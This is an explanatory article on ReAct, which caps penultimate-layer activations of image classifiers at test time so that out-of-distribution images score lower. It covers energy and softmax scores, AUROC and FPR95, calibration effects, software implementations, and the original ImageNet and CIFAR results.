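# Clipping activations at test time to reduce overconfidence on out-of-distribution images

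## Why are image classifiers confident about unfamiliar images, and how is detection measured?

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts images into a list of classes fixed before training. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, has ten classes of animals and vehicles, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of objects. After training, the classifier may receive images of other things. A network that sorts dogs by breed will still output a breed for a picture of a sofa, often with high confidence. Images are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same kind of data as the training set and have the same classes. Images unlike the training data are out-of-distribution (OOD), which here mostly means that they belong to none of the classifier's classes. OOD detection is the task of telling the two groups apart, so that a system can withhold its answer or pass the image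 to a person.

In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) proposed capping unusually large values in the network's last hidden layer at test time, without changing how the network is trained, so that OOD images score lower than ID images. The name is short for "rectified activations" and is unrelated to the language-model prompting method also called ReAct.

### From pixels to probabilities

The pixel values pass through a stack of layers, each made of many units. A unit typically takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds an offset, and applies a nonlinear function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, t), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its output has no upper limit. A unit's output for a given image is called its activation.

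The last hidden layer, or penultimate layer, produces a vector h(x) of activations for the image x. In the ResNet-18 network that Sun and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, this vector has 512 entries. A final linear layer then computes one raw score, a logit, for each class k:

$$f_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

Here w_k holds the weights for class k and b_k is a constant. One very large activation can move a logit a long way if its weight is not close to zero. The softmax function converts the K logits into probabilities:

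$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The softmax probabilities of the known classes always sum to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these". A ten-class network is least confident when it assigns 10% to every class. Its outputs are rarely close to that in practice, because the softmax exponentiates the logits and so turns small differences between them into large ratios between probabilities. A class whose logit is 4 higher than another's gets about 55 times the probability.

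The softmax also discards information, because its output depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 97.6%, and so do logits of 2, −2 and −3, although the second set reflects much weaker evidence for every class.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. Its average confidence in its top class was 91% on random noise and 92% on printed letters. The network used a smooth relative of the ReLU, so overconfidence is not limited to one activation function.

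### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for almost any input to a ReLU network, multiplying all the input's values by a large enough number brings the softmax confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, within each of which every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input x is scaled by a growing factor α, the point αx moves outward along a straight line. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the point eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit for each class k has the form α·s_k + a_k, where s_k and a_k are fixed. The logit with the largest slope s_k exceeds the others by a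 margin that grows with α, so the softmax probability of that class tends to 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak. Dividing all logits by a constant does not prevent this overconfidence, because the margin still grows without limit.

Real images do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, since pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested how much it matters. They scaled up random noise until ordinarily trained networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then forced the scaled pixels back into the valid range. On every dataset they tried, the networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting noise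 images.

The effect is milder with ordinary pictures. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average top probability of 94.9% on its own test images, 80.0% on house numbers and 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 other classes. The theorem shows what the architecture permits, but it does not by itself explain the 80%, because a photograph of a house number is not a CIFAR-10 picture scaled towards infinity. It does trace the weakness to logits that can grow without limit. Capping the penultimate activations bounds the logits, so the last step of the proof no longer holds, but bounded logits can still give a probability very near 1.

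### Turning confidence into a detector

Confidence does fall on unfamiliar images, but not by enough for the percentage to be taken at face value. A detector only needs a score S(x) that tends to be higher for ID images than for OOD images, and this score need not be a probability. The detector computes the score for each image and compares it with a threshold λ, accepting the image as ID if S(x) ≥ λ and rejecting it as OOD otherwise.

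Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is simply the probability of the top class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x)$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back to the logits and proposed the energy score:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

(They define energy with a minus sign and use its negative for detection, so a higher score means the image is more like ID data.) The largest logit dominates the sum, and the score keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. For the two sets of logits above, 5, 1, 0 and 2, −2, −3, the MSP is the same, but the energy scores are 5.02 and 2.02. The logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the useful signal.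 Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a CIFAR-10 image and a house number have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

They also argue that training raises this score for ID images, but the argument is incomplete because the usual training loss does not fix the level that the energy score measures. The loss depends on the logits only through the softmax, so adding the same number to every logit leaves it unchanged. The higher scores of ID images are a fairly dependable empirical regularity.

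*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) presents ODIN, which still uses the top softmax probability as its score. ODIN first divides the logits by a large constant and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that probability. The shift tends to raise it more for ID images than for OOD images. On one CIFAR-10 network, with a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, ODIN cut the share of wrongly accepted OOD images from 34.7% to 4.3%, after tuning on 1,000 held-out images from the same OOD dataset.

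MSP, energy and ODIN are post-hoc methods, meaning they work on a trained network without changing its training. All three depend on the logits, so any of them can be applied after editing the penultimate activations.

### AUROC and FPR95

Two numbers dominate the comparison of detectors. Suppose that a detector scores 20 ID images and 20 OOD images as follows.

| Score | ID images | OOD images |
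|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 15 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution (ID) image scores higher than a random out-of-distribution (OOD) image. In an example with 20 images of each kind, there are 400 pairs. Eighteen of the ID images score higher than all 20 OOD images, which makes 360 pairs, and the other two score higher than 15 each, which adds 30. The AUROC is therefore 390/400, or 97.5%. Random guessing would give 50%.

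FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the error rate on one group of images at the threshold that correctly classifies 95% of the other group. Lower is better. The same detector and scores can give different values depending on which group counts as positive. If ID images are positive, a threshold of 6 accepts 19 of the 20, or 95%, but also accepts the five OOD images that scored 7 or 8, so FPR95 is 25%. If OOD images are positive, the detector must reject everything that scores 7 or less to catch 19 of the 20. It then also rejects two ID images, so FPR95 is 10%.

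Both conventions are in use. Sun and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues all treat ID images as positive. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) did the same in *OpenOOD*, a public benchmark suite for these methods, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) treat OOD images as positive in *OpenOOD v1.5*. An FPR95 from the ReAct paper and one from OpenOOD v1.5 are therefore not interchangeable. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists papers that cite one another yet switch convention without explanation. AUROC is the same under either convention, because swapping the groups reverses both the labels and the direction of the score, so the same 390 pairs count as correct.

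The ID-positive version has a practical advantage because a developer can set its threshold using only ID images and keep it regardless of which unfamiliar images appear later. Setting the threshold for the OOD-positive version requires a sample of unfamiliar images, and the result depends on that sample.

The same improvement can look much larger in FPR95 than in AUROC. On a CIFAR-10 network and six OOD datasets, Liu and colleagues found that replacing MSP with the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the average AUROC by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%. A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many OOD images at a given threshold. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) ran ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network with a single threshold that wrongly rejected 5% of ID images.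 The detector missed 4.3% of images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but 50.9% of images of house numbers, even though its AUROC on the house numbers was 89.9%.

### New classes and changed conditions

Results also depend on how closely the test images resemble the training classes. Near-OOD images are very similar to those classes, and far-OOD images are clearly different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the bottles and apples in CIFAR-100 are near-OOD because they are the same kind of small photograph but show different objects. House numbers and close-ups of textures are far-OOD because they differ in both style and content.

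Near-OOD and far-OOD images are harder to separate for ImageNet because its 1,000 classes already cover so much. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them, so near-OOD is the harder group partly because of how it was defined. On their ImageNet benchmark, MSP has an AUROC of 76.0% on near-OOD images and 85.2% on far-OOD images. The energy score reaches 75.9% and 89.5%, so it outperforms MSP only on far-OOD images. Near-OOD images are not always harder to detect, however. On CIFAR-100, where images were grouped by content, MSP did slightly better on near-OOD images (80.3%) than on far-OOD ones (77.8%).

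An image can also be unfamiliar because the conditions have changed while the class has not. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats this covariate shift, as when familiar categories appear at night, as a separate axis from semantic shift, in which a new category such as a bicycle appears. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a medical example from chest X-rays. For a network trained to recognise COVID-19 on images from one source, chest X-rays from another hospital are covariate-shifted ID images, and the detector should accept them. X-rays of bones are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD, and the detector should reject both.

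Existing detectors do not reliably distinguish unfamiliar classes from familiar classes shown under changed conditions. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and re-collected images of ImageNet's own classes to the ID side of the test, the near-OOD AUROC of MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors lost more than ten points. They consider this a failure because a blurry image of a dog still shows a dog. Flagging such images may still be useful, since the classifier's own accuracy fell from 76% to 54% once they were added, and a flagged image may also be misclassified. But a poor image and an unfamiliar class call for different responses. Sun and colleagues designed ReAct only to detect unfamiliar classes, and they expect the classifier to label familiar ones even when conditions have changed.

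## How does clipping work, step by step?

ReAct changes one step of the classifier's calculation. The network processes an image as usual up to the penultimate layer. ReAct then replaces every activation above a threshold c by c:

$$\bar{h}_i(x) = \min(h_i(x),\, c)$$

The same c applies to every unit. With c = 1, activations of 0.3, 0.9 and 4.0 become 0.3, 0.9 and 1. The final linear layer keeps its weights and constants, and computes new logits from the clipped activations:

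$$\bar{f}_k(x) = w_k \cdot \bar{h}(x) + b_k$$

Subtracting the old logit from the new one shows what clipping does to each class:

$$\bar{f}_k(x) - f_k(x) = -\sum_{i:\, h_i(x) > c} w_{k,i}\,(h_i(x) - c)$$

Clipping changes the logits only through units whose activations are above the threshold c. Clipping such a unit lowers the logit of any class for which the unit has a positive weight and raises the logit of any class for which the weight is negative.

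Clipping needs a separate score function to detect out-of-distribution images, as *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out about methods of this kind. By default, Sun and colleagues compute the energy score from the logits obtained after clipping and compare it with the threshold λ. MSP and ODIN can also use these logits. Sun and colleagues consider ReAct less compatible with the Mahalanobis score, which ignores the logits and measures how far an image's activations lie from each class's average activations.

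### The procedure

Sun and colleagues set the clipping threshold c using in-distribution data. They choose a percentile p, for example 90, and set c so that p% of in-distribution activations lie below it.

1. Run a sample of ID images through the trained network and record their penultimate activations.
2. Put the activations of all images and all units into one list, and take its p-th percentile as c.
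3. Clip the activations of a set of ID images at c, compute their scores, and choose λ so that the detector accepts most of them, typically 95%.
4. For each new image, compute the penultimate activations, clip them at c, and compute the logits and the score.
5. If the score is below λ, reject the image as OOD. Otherwise, output a class label, which can come from the original activations.

Step 3 has to use clipped scores, because clipping changes the scores of ID images too. Step 5 uses the original activations, so the accepted images get the same labels as they would without ReAct.

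*GEN* (2023), which proposes another detection score, describes step 2 in detail. The activations of m units on N images form a list of N × m numbers, and c is a single quantile of that list. With 1,000 images and 512 units, the list has 512,000 numbers, and about 51,200 of them exceed c when p is 90. At this setting, ReAct clips about 51 of the 512 activations in an average ID image, so it depends on OOD images losing more activation.

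*GEN* also tests a variant of ReAct that needs no ID data because it computes the percentile from the current image's activations alone. On a ResNet-50-D trained on ImageNet, the energy score had an average AUROC of 71.3%. The variant raised it only to 71.6%, while ordinary ReAct, which uses the same threshold for every image, raised it to 77.7%. This is probably because a per-image percentile clips the same share of units in every image, so an image with many large activations simply gets a higher threshold. On another network, RepVGG, ordinary ReAct did considerable harm and the variant helped slightly.

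Some implementations clip earlier. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) clips before the last max-pooling layer, when the feature map still has separate values for different parts of the image. For a given c, clipping before or after max-pooling gives the same result, because clipping never makes a smaller value exceed a larger one. But c itself will differ, because the percentile is computed from the values before pooling rather than after. With average pooling, the order matters even for the same c. For example, if c is 1, the values 0 and 3 average to 1.5, which is then clipped to 1. Clipping them first gives 0 and 1, which average to 0.5.

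### What it needs and what it costs

ReAct needs a trained network, access to its penultimate layer, and some ID images. The images need no labels because steps 1 to 3 use only activations and scores. Once p is chosen, ReAct requires no retraining or OOD images. It also works on networks retrained for better detection. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) fine-tunes a classifier, then clips its activations before computing the energy score.

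Setting the clipping threshold takes one forward pass over the sample of ID images and a percentile calculation. Clipping then adds only 2,048 comparisons per image in an ImageNet ResNet-50, one for each penultimate unit. If the original logits are also needed, the final layer must run twice, which adds about 2 million multiplications to the roughly 4 billion for the whole network. By comparison, ODIN has to compute a gradient back to the pixels and run the network again. *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which applies ReAct to networks that learn new classes in stages, also describes such post-hoc methods as computationally efficient and easy to add.

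### A worked example

This example uses a network with four penultimate units and two classes, A and B. The weights are (2, 2, 2, −1) for A and (−1, −1, 0, 2) for B, there are no bias terms, and the clipping threshold c is 1. The ID image has moderate activations in the three units that favour A. The OOD image has one very large activation and little else.

| | ID image | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
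| Activations | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 3.0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Clipped activations | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 1.0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Logits for A and B before clipping | 5.1, −1.6 | 6.2, −2.7 |
| Logits for A and B after clipping | 5.1, −1.6 | 2.2, −0.7 |
| Energy score before clipping | 5.10 | 6.20 |
| Energy score after clipping | 5.10 | 2.25 |
| Top probability before clipping | 99.88% | 99.99% |
| Top probability after clipping | 99.88% | 94.8% |

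Before clipping, the OOD image has the higher energy score, so any λ that accepts the ID image also accepts the OOD image. The OOD score is high because the second unit's activation of 3.0 contributes 6.0 of the 6.2 in the logit for A. Clipping lowers that activation by 2.0 and, because its weight is 2, lowers the logit by 4.0. The ID image has no activation above 1, so its score doesn't change. Any λ between 2.25 and 5.10 now separates the two images.

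### Better detection is different from lower confidence

After clipping, the softmax still gives the OOD image in the example a 94.8% probability of being an A. The detector has improved because it depends only on how the two images are ranked, and that ranking has changed. MSP now ranks them correctly too, since 94.8% is below the in-distribution image's 99.88%, and a threshold of 97% would reject the OOD image. But someone who reads the 94.8% as a probability would conclude that the image is almost certainly an A, when it is neither an A nor a B.

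In this example, clipping lowers the overall level of the logits, which the energy score tracks, by almost 4. It also shrinks the gap between the logits, which determines the softmax probabilities, from 8.9 to 2.9, but a gap of 2.9 still gives high confidence. Much larger gaps are possible even with activations capped. For example, an image with clipped activations of 1, 1, 1 and 0 would have logits of 6 and −2 and a top probability of 99.97%.

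Clipping can also make the network more confident. Suppose an image has activations of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 3.0. Its logits are 2.2 for A and 4.2 for B, so the network predicts B with a probability of 88.1%. Clipping the last activation to 1 changes the logits to 4.2 for A and 0.2 for B, so the network predicts A with a probability of 98.2%. The energy score falls slightly, from 4.33 to 4.22. Because clipping can change the label, Sun and colleagues suggest using the original activations to classify an image once the detector has accepted it. If a system also uses the original activations to compute the probabilities it reports, ReAct doesn't reduce its stated confidence, and the user still sees 99.99% when the detector accepts the OOD image.

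Calibration is the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. In a well-calibrated network, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration*, Tao, Dong and Xu (2024) measured how clipping affects calibration. They do not cite ReAct, but they clip the same layer. According to *Probability Bounding* (2025), their method limits activations to the range from −c to c, which is the same as min(h, c) for a layer ending in a ReLU. Tao, Dong and Xu measured calibration using the expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting answers into 15 groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size.

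For a ResNet-50 on ID images, clipping reduced that error from 4.34% to 1.10% on CIFAR-10, from 17.52% to 3.98% on CIFAR-100 and from 3.69% to 1.74% on ImageNet. In most cases clipping did better than temperature scaling, the standard remedy, which divides all logits by one constant. A vision transformer improved only from 5.24% to 5.04% because it had little extreme confidence to remove. Its confidence never exceeded 99% on the ImageNet test images, whereas the ResNet-50's did so more than 3,000 times.

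Tao and colleagues explain the gain by comparing CIFAR-10 images that the network classified with over 95% confidence. The misclassified images had much larger activations in some units than the correctly classified ones, so clipping affected them more. Clipping raised the entropy of their softmax probabilities, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, from 0.08 to 0.57. For the correctly classified images, entropy rose only from 0.003 to 0.15. ReAct relies on a similar difference between out-of-distribution and in-distribution images.

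These results do not apply directly to ReAct, because the thresholds serve different purposes. Tao and colleagues chose c to maximize the probability of the correct labels on held-out ID images. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, that gave c = 2.06, about twice the value of 1.0 that Sun and colleagues used for detection with the same architecture. When Tao and colleagues lowered c to 0.15 on CIFAR-10, the network kept roughly its original accuracy, but its calibration error exceeded 25%, which they attribute to underconfidence in correct answers. So a threshold that works well for detection may worsen calibration on ID images.

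The experiments also leave out OOD images. Every answer is wrong for images that belong to none of the classes, so the calibration error on them equals the average confidence. Sun and colleagues evaluate detection by how well the scores separate in-distribution from OOD images, which doesn't show how much clipping lowers the average confidence on OOD images.

Tao and colleagues also improved calibration by clipping the logits instead of the penultimate-layer activations. Calibration error on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.21%, nearly as low as with clipped activations. Capping an activation changes the logit of every class for which the unit has a non-zero weight, whereas capping a logit leaves the other classes' logits unchanged.

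### ReLU6, an earlier cap

Researchers were already capping activations before 2021. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10*, Krizhevsky (2010) used units that compute min(max(t, 0), 6), a function now known as ReLU6. Krizhevsky trained the network with this cap and found that it helped the network learn sparse features (ones that are zero for most images) earlier. Krizhevsky lowered the cap to 1 before passing on the first layer's outputs, because a wide range of values in the lower layers led the network to memorise its training images. This lost little detail, since 79% of the activations were exactly zero and few exceeded 1.

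ReLU6 later became common in networks for mobile phones. *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (2021) quotes the designers of one such network, MobileNetV2, who chose ReLU6 because it is robust in low-precision computation, where a limited range of values helps.

A network trained with ReLU6 can adjust its weights to the cap, whereas ReAct adds a cap after the weights have been learned. ReLU6 caps every network's activations at 6, so it would leave the activation of 3.0 in the worked example unchanged. ReAct's threshold is set from the network's own activations and is usually much lower. The two can therefore work together, and Sun and colleagues found that ReAct improved detection on MobileNetV2, which uses ReLU6, among other networks.

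### Software

Several open-source libraries include ReAct, and the code is short. To score an image, pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.react* clips the activations, runs the rest of the network and computes the energy score. The libraries differ mainly in how they set the clipping threshold c.

The detectors library follows the procedure above, with the 90th percentile as its default. To save memory, it uses at most 2.56 million recorded activations, which is 1,250 images for a network with 2,048 penultimate units. The scio library has the same default percentile and an option to clip unusually low activations too. In oodeel's *OOD methods*, users can switch on ReAct for other detectors, but the code stops with an error if no ID dataset is provided. The demonstration in oodeel's *ReAct method* trains a small network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and treats 5 to 9 as OOD.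 Clipping improved all five scores tested, and with the energy score it reduced FPR95 from 39.5% to 17.5%.

By contrast, pytorch-ood sets c to a fixed default of 1.0 instead of estimating it, and its CIFAR-10 benchmark script uses the same number. That is the 90th percentile for Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but the scale of activations varies between networks. On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks that Tao and colleagues tested, the best thresholds for calibration were between 0.23 and 0.45. On a network with activations that small, a cap of 1.0 might clip almost nothing, and a user who kept the default could wrongly conclude that ReAct has no effect.

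## How much did clipping improve detection in the original experiments?

Sun and colleagues tested ReAct in 2021 on two ImageNet classifiers and on smaller networks that they trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Clipping helped most with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where it cut the average FPR95 of the energy score from 58.41% to 31.43%. The other networks gained less, and on some test sets clipping made detection worse. All the FPR95 values below treat ID images as positive.

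### The ImageNet benchmark

The four OOD test sets come from Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, who wanted a harder test than the small pictures most researchers were using. They had trained a network on subsets of ImageNet and found that the FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. Their benchmark consists of:

- **iNaturalist:** 10,000 photographs from 110 classes of plants
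- **SUN:** 10,000 photographs from 50 classes of mostly natural scenes, such as forests and icebergs
- **Places:** 10,000 photographs from 50 classes in another scene collection
- **Textures:** 5,640 images of patterns, such as stripes and cobwebs

For the first three sets, Huang and Li hand-picked classes they judged to be missing from ImageNet. They used the whole Textures collection. SUN and Places share 38 of their 50 class names, including badlands, creek and wheat field, so half of the average over the four sets depends on how well a detector handles landscapes.

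Sun and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. It was probably the standard PyTorch version, which Sun and Li (2021) used in *DICE* with identical baseline results. They resized each image to 224 × 224 pixels, clipped the 2,048 penultimate-layer activations at c = 1.0 and computed the energy score. This threshold corresponds to p = 90, which they chose from seven candidates using images of random noise rather than the four test sets.

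### Results with ResNet-50

| OOD set | FPR95, no clipping | FPR95, clipping | AUROC, no clipping | AUROC, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 | 20.38 | 89.95 | 96.22 |
| SUN | 59.26 | 24.20 | 85.89 | 94.20 |
| Places | 64.92 | 33.85 | 82.86 | 91.58 |
| Textures | 53.72 | 47.30 | 85.99 | 89.80 |
| Average | 58.41 | 31.43 | 86.17 | 92.95 |

On iNaturalist, SUN and Places, clipping lowered FPR95 by 31 to 35 percentage points. Out of 10,000 plant photographs, the detector wrongly accepted about 2,040 with clipping, compared with 5,570 without it.

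Clipping lowered FPR95 by only 6.4 points on Textures, which went from the easiest of the four sets by this measure to the hardest. The network's activations contain enough information to reject more of these images. Sun and Li reduced FPR95 on Textures to 31.72% with the same network by removing the less important weights from the final layer instead of clipping. Their method did worse than clipping on the other three sets.

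Choosing classes by name did not remove all the overlap with ImageNet. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of several test sets, leaving out unclear cases. They found objects from ImageNet's classes in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of the Textures images and 2.5% of the iNaturalist images. Some Places classes, such as cornfield and hayfield, match ImageNet classes (corn and hay), and the striped images in Textures often show zebras. SUN, which they did not survey, also includes cornfields and hayfields.

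This overlap can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Accepting a picture of a zebra because the network recognises the zebra counts as an error, while rejecting the picture counts as a success. Both effects probably influenced the ReAct results. With clipping, the detector rejected 66% of the Places images, but only about 45% of the Places images were unclear or free of ImageNet objects. So at least about a fifth of the Places images contained an ImageNet object and were still rejected.

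Newer networks do much better on this benchmark. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors with EVA02-L, a strong recent network. The lowest FPR95 that any detector reached was 1.2% on iNaturalist, 21.2% on Textures and 25.3% on Places. On small samples of Textures and Places from which Bitterwolf and colleagues had removed the ImageNet objects, it was 9.7% and 9.2%.

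### The advertised 25.05% reduction

According to the abstract of the ReAct paper, ReAct reduces FPR95 by 25.05% "compared to the previous best method". That figure is in percentage points, since FPR95 fell from 56.48% to 31.43%, a relative reduction of 44%. The earlier method was ODIN, as Sun (2023) states in *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*.

ReAct clips the activations and also uses a different score from ODIN, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. Adding clipping to the energy score improved the result by 26.98 points, or 46% in relative terms. The advertised improvement is slightly smaller because it is measured against ODIN, which did a little better than the unclipped energy score.

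ODIN was the best of four baselines. The others were the energy score, MSP (66.95% FPR95) and the Mahalanobis score (87.43%). Sun and colleagues did not include KL matching, which compares an image's softmax probabilities with a typical set of probabilities for each class. Huang and Li had tested KL matching on the same four OOD sets with another network, where its average FPR95 was 54.30% and ODIN's was 72.99%. KL matching might not have beaten ODIN on the ResNet-50, but leaving it out weakens the claim about the previous best method. The omission doesn't affect the comparison with the unclipped energy score.

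### MobileNet-v2

Sun and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with the much smaller MobileNet-v2, again with p = 90. Clipping reduced the average FPR95 of the energy score from 62.39% to 45.02% and raised AUROC from 84.91% to 89.47%. The 17.4-point reduction in FPR95 is substantial but much smaller than the 27-point reduction with ResNet-50. The FPR95 with clipping was also 9.2 points lower than ODIN's 54.20%.

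The gains with MobileNet-v2 were also more even, ranging from 15.0 points on SUN to 19.6 on Textures. Textures had the smallest gain with ResNet-50 but the largest with MobileNet-v2, so the images alone can't explain the weak result on ResNet-50. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar improvement for ResNet-50, from 57.48% to 30.77%, but a smaller one for MobileNet-v2, from 58.87% to 48.91%.

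### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

For the CIFAR experiments, Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and set c at the 90th percentile. The six OOD sets were house numbers (SVHN), textures, and four sets made up mainly of scenes. LSUN-Crop contains small patches cut from scene photographs, while LSUN-Resize contains whole photographs shrunk to the same size. The table gives the FPR95 of the energy score.

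| OOD set | CIFAR-10, no clipping | CIFAR-10, clipping | CIFAR-100, no clipping | CIFAR-100, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 54.41 | 49.77 | 81.74 | 70.81 |
| LSUN-Crop | 10.19 | 16.99 | 34.78 | 39.99 |
| LSUN-Resize | 23.45 | 17.94 | 73.57 | 54.47 |
| iSUN | 27.52 | 20.84 | 73.36 | 51.89 |
| Textures | 55.23 | 47.96 | 85.87 | 59.15 |
| Places365 | 42.77 | 43.97 | 82.23 | 81.33 |
| Average | 35.60 | 32.91 | 71.93 | 59.61 |

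On CIFAR-100, the average fell by 12.3 points, and AUROC rose from 82.82% to 87.48%. The largest gain was on Textures, at nearly 27 points, while Places365 barely changed. With the ImageNet ResNet-50, by contrast, clipping helped a great deal on scenes and little on textures.

On CIFAR-10, average FPR95 fell by only 2.7 points, and average AUROC rose from 93.57% to 94.27%. Clipping made detection worse on LSUN-Crop, raising FPR95 from 10.19% to 16.99% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 34.78% to 39.99% for the CIFAR-100 network. Without clipping, the energy score separated LSUN-Crop from the ID images better than it separated any other set. Clipping removes some useful information from ID images, and this loss probably matters more when there is little overconfidence to correct.

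The CIFAR-10 gain is small enough that it may not carry over to other networks. Each result comes from a single trained network, and when Sun and Li ran their own method five times on CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 had a standard deviation of 1.58 points. They also tested ReAct on DenseNet-101, where the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell only from 26.55% to 26.45%. Clipping made detection worse on five of the six sets, but it lowered FPR95 on Textures from 56.12% to 43.58%, which offset the losses. On CIFAR-100, the DenseNet's average fell from 68.45% to 62.27%, about half the gain with ResNet-18.

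### Gains with other scores

Sun and colleagues also combined clipping with MSP and ODIN. These are the average FPR95 values before and after clipping:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.71 → 53.81 | 80.72 → 75.45 | 66.95 → 58.28 |
| ODIN | 31.10 → 28.81 | 66.21 → 59.91 | 56.48 → 44.10 |
| Energy | 35.60 → 32.91 | 71.93 → 59.61 | 58.41 → 31.43 |

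Clipping improved every average, but on ImageNet it lowered FPR95 by 27.0 points with the energy score and by only 12.4 with ODIN and 8.7 with MSP. Much of ReAct's main result therefore depends on pairing clipping with the energy score.

One likely reason is that the energy score depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. MSP can therefore benefit only when clipping changes the gaps between logits.

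ODIN has the same limitation, although it measures the gaps differently. Sun and Li set T, the constant by which ODIN divides the logits, to 1,000, and left out the pixel shift on ImageNet because it brought no further improvement. For K classes, with largest logit f_max and average logit m, the top probability is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max} - m}{T}\right)$$

This ranks images by how far the top logit exceeds the average logit, so lowering all the logits equally doesn't change the ranking either.

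The advantage of the energy score looks smaller in AUROC. On ImageNet, clipping raised AUROC by 5.1 points with MSP, 5.3 with ODIN and 6.8 with the energy score. Clipping improved the overall ranking of images by similar amounts for all three scores, but it moved many more OOD images below the FPR95 threshold with the energy score.

Sun and colleagues recommend the energy score, partly because it has no settings to tune. It was clearly the best choice on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 its FPR95 after clipping was almost the same as ODIN's. On CIFAR-10, ODIN had a lower FPR95 even without clipping (31.10%) than the energy score had with it (32.91%).

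### Clipping other layers

A ResNet processes an image through four groups of layers, and ReAct clips the output of the last one. To test whether the choice of layer matters, Sun and colleagues clipped the output of each group in turn and computed the energy score as before.

| Where they clipped | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 71.93 | 82.82 | 58.41 | 86.17 |
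| Group 1 | 90.86 | 68.17 | 84.83 | 74.88 |
| Group 2 | 84.12 | 75.32 | 76.25 | 79.37 |
| Group 3 | 73.40 | 80.91 | 63.87 | 86.46 |
| Group 4 (ReAct) | 59.61 | 87.48 | 31.43 | 92.95 |

Clipping any of the first three groups gave a higher FPR95 than no clipping, and the harm was greatest in the earliest layers. AUROC also fell, except for group 3 on ImageNet, where it rose by 0.3 points. Sun and colleagues give only one result for each group, so a higher threshold might have done less harm in the early layers.

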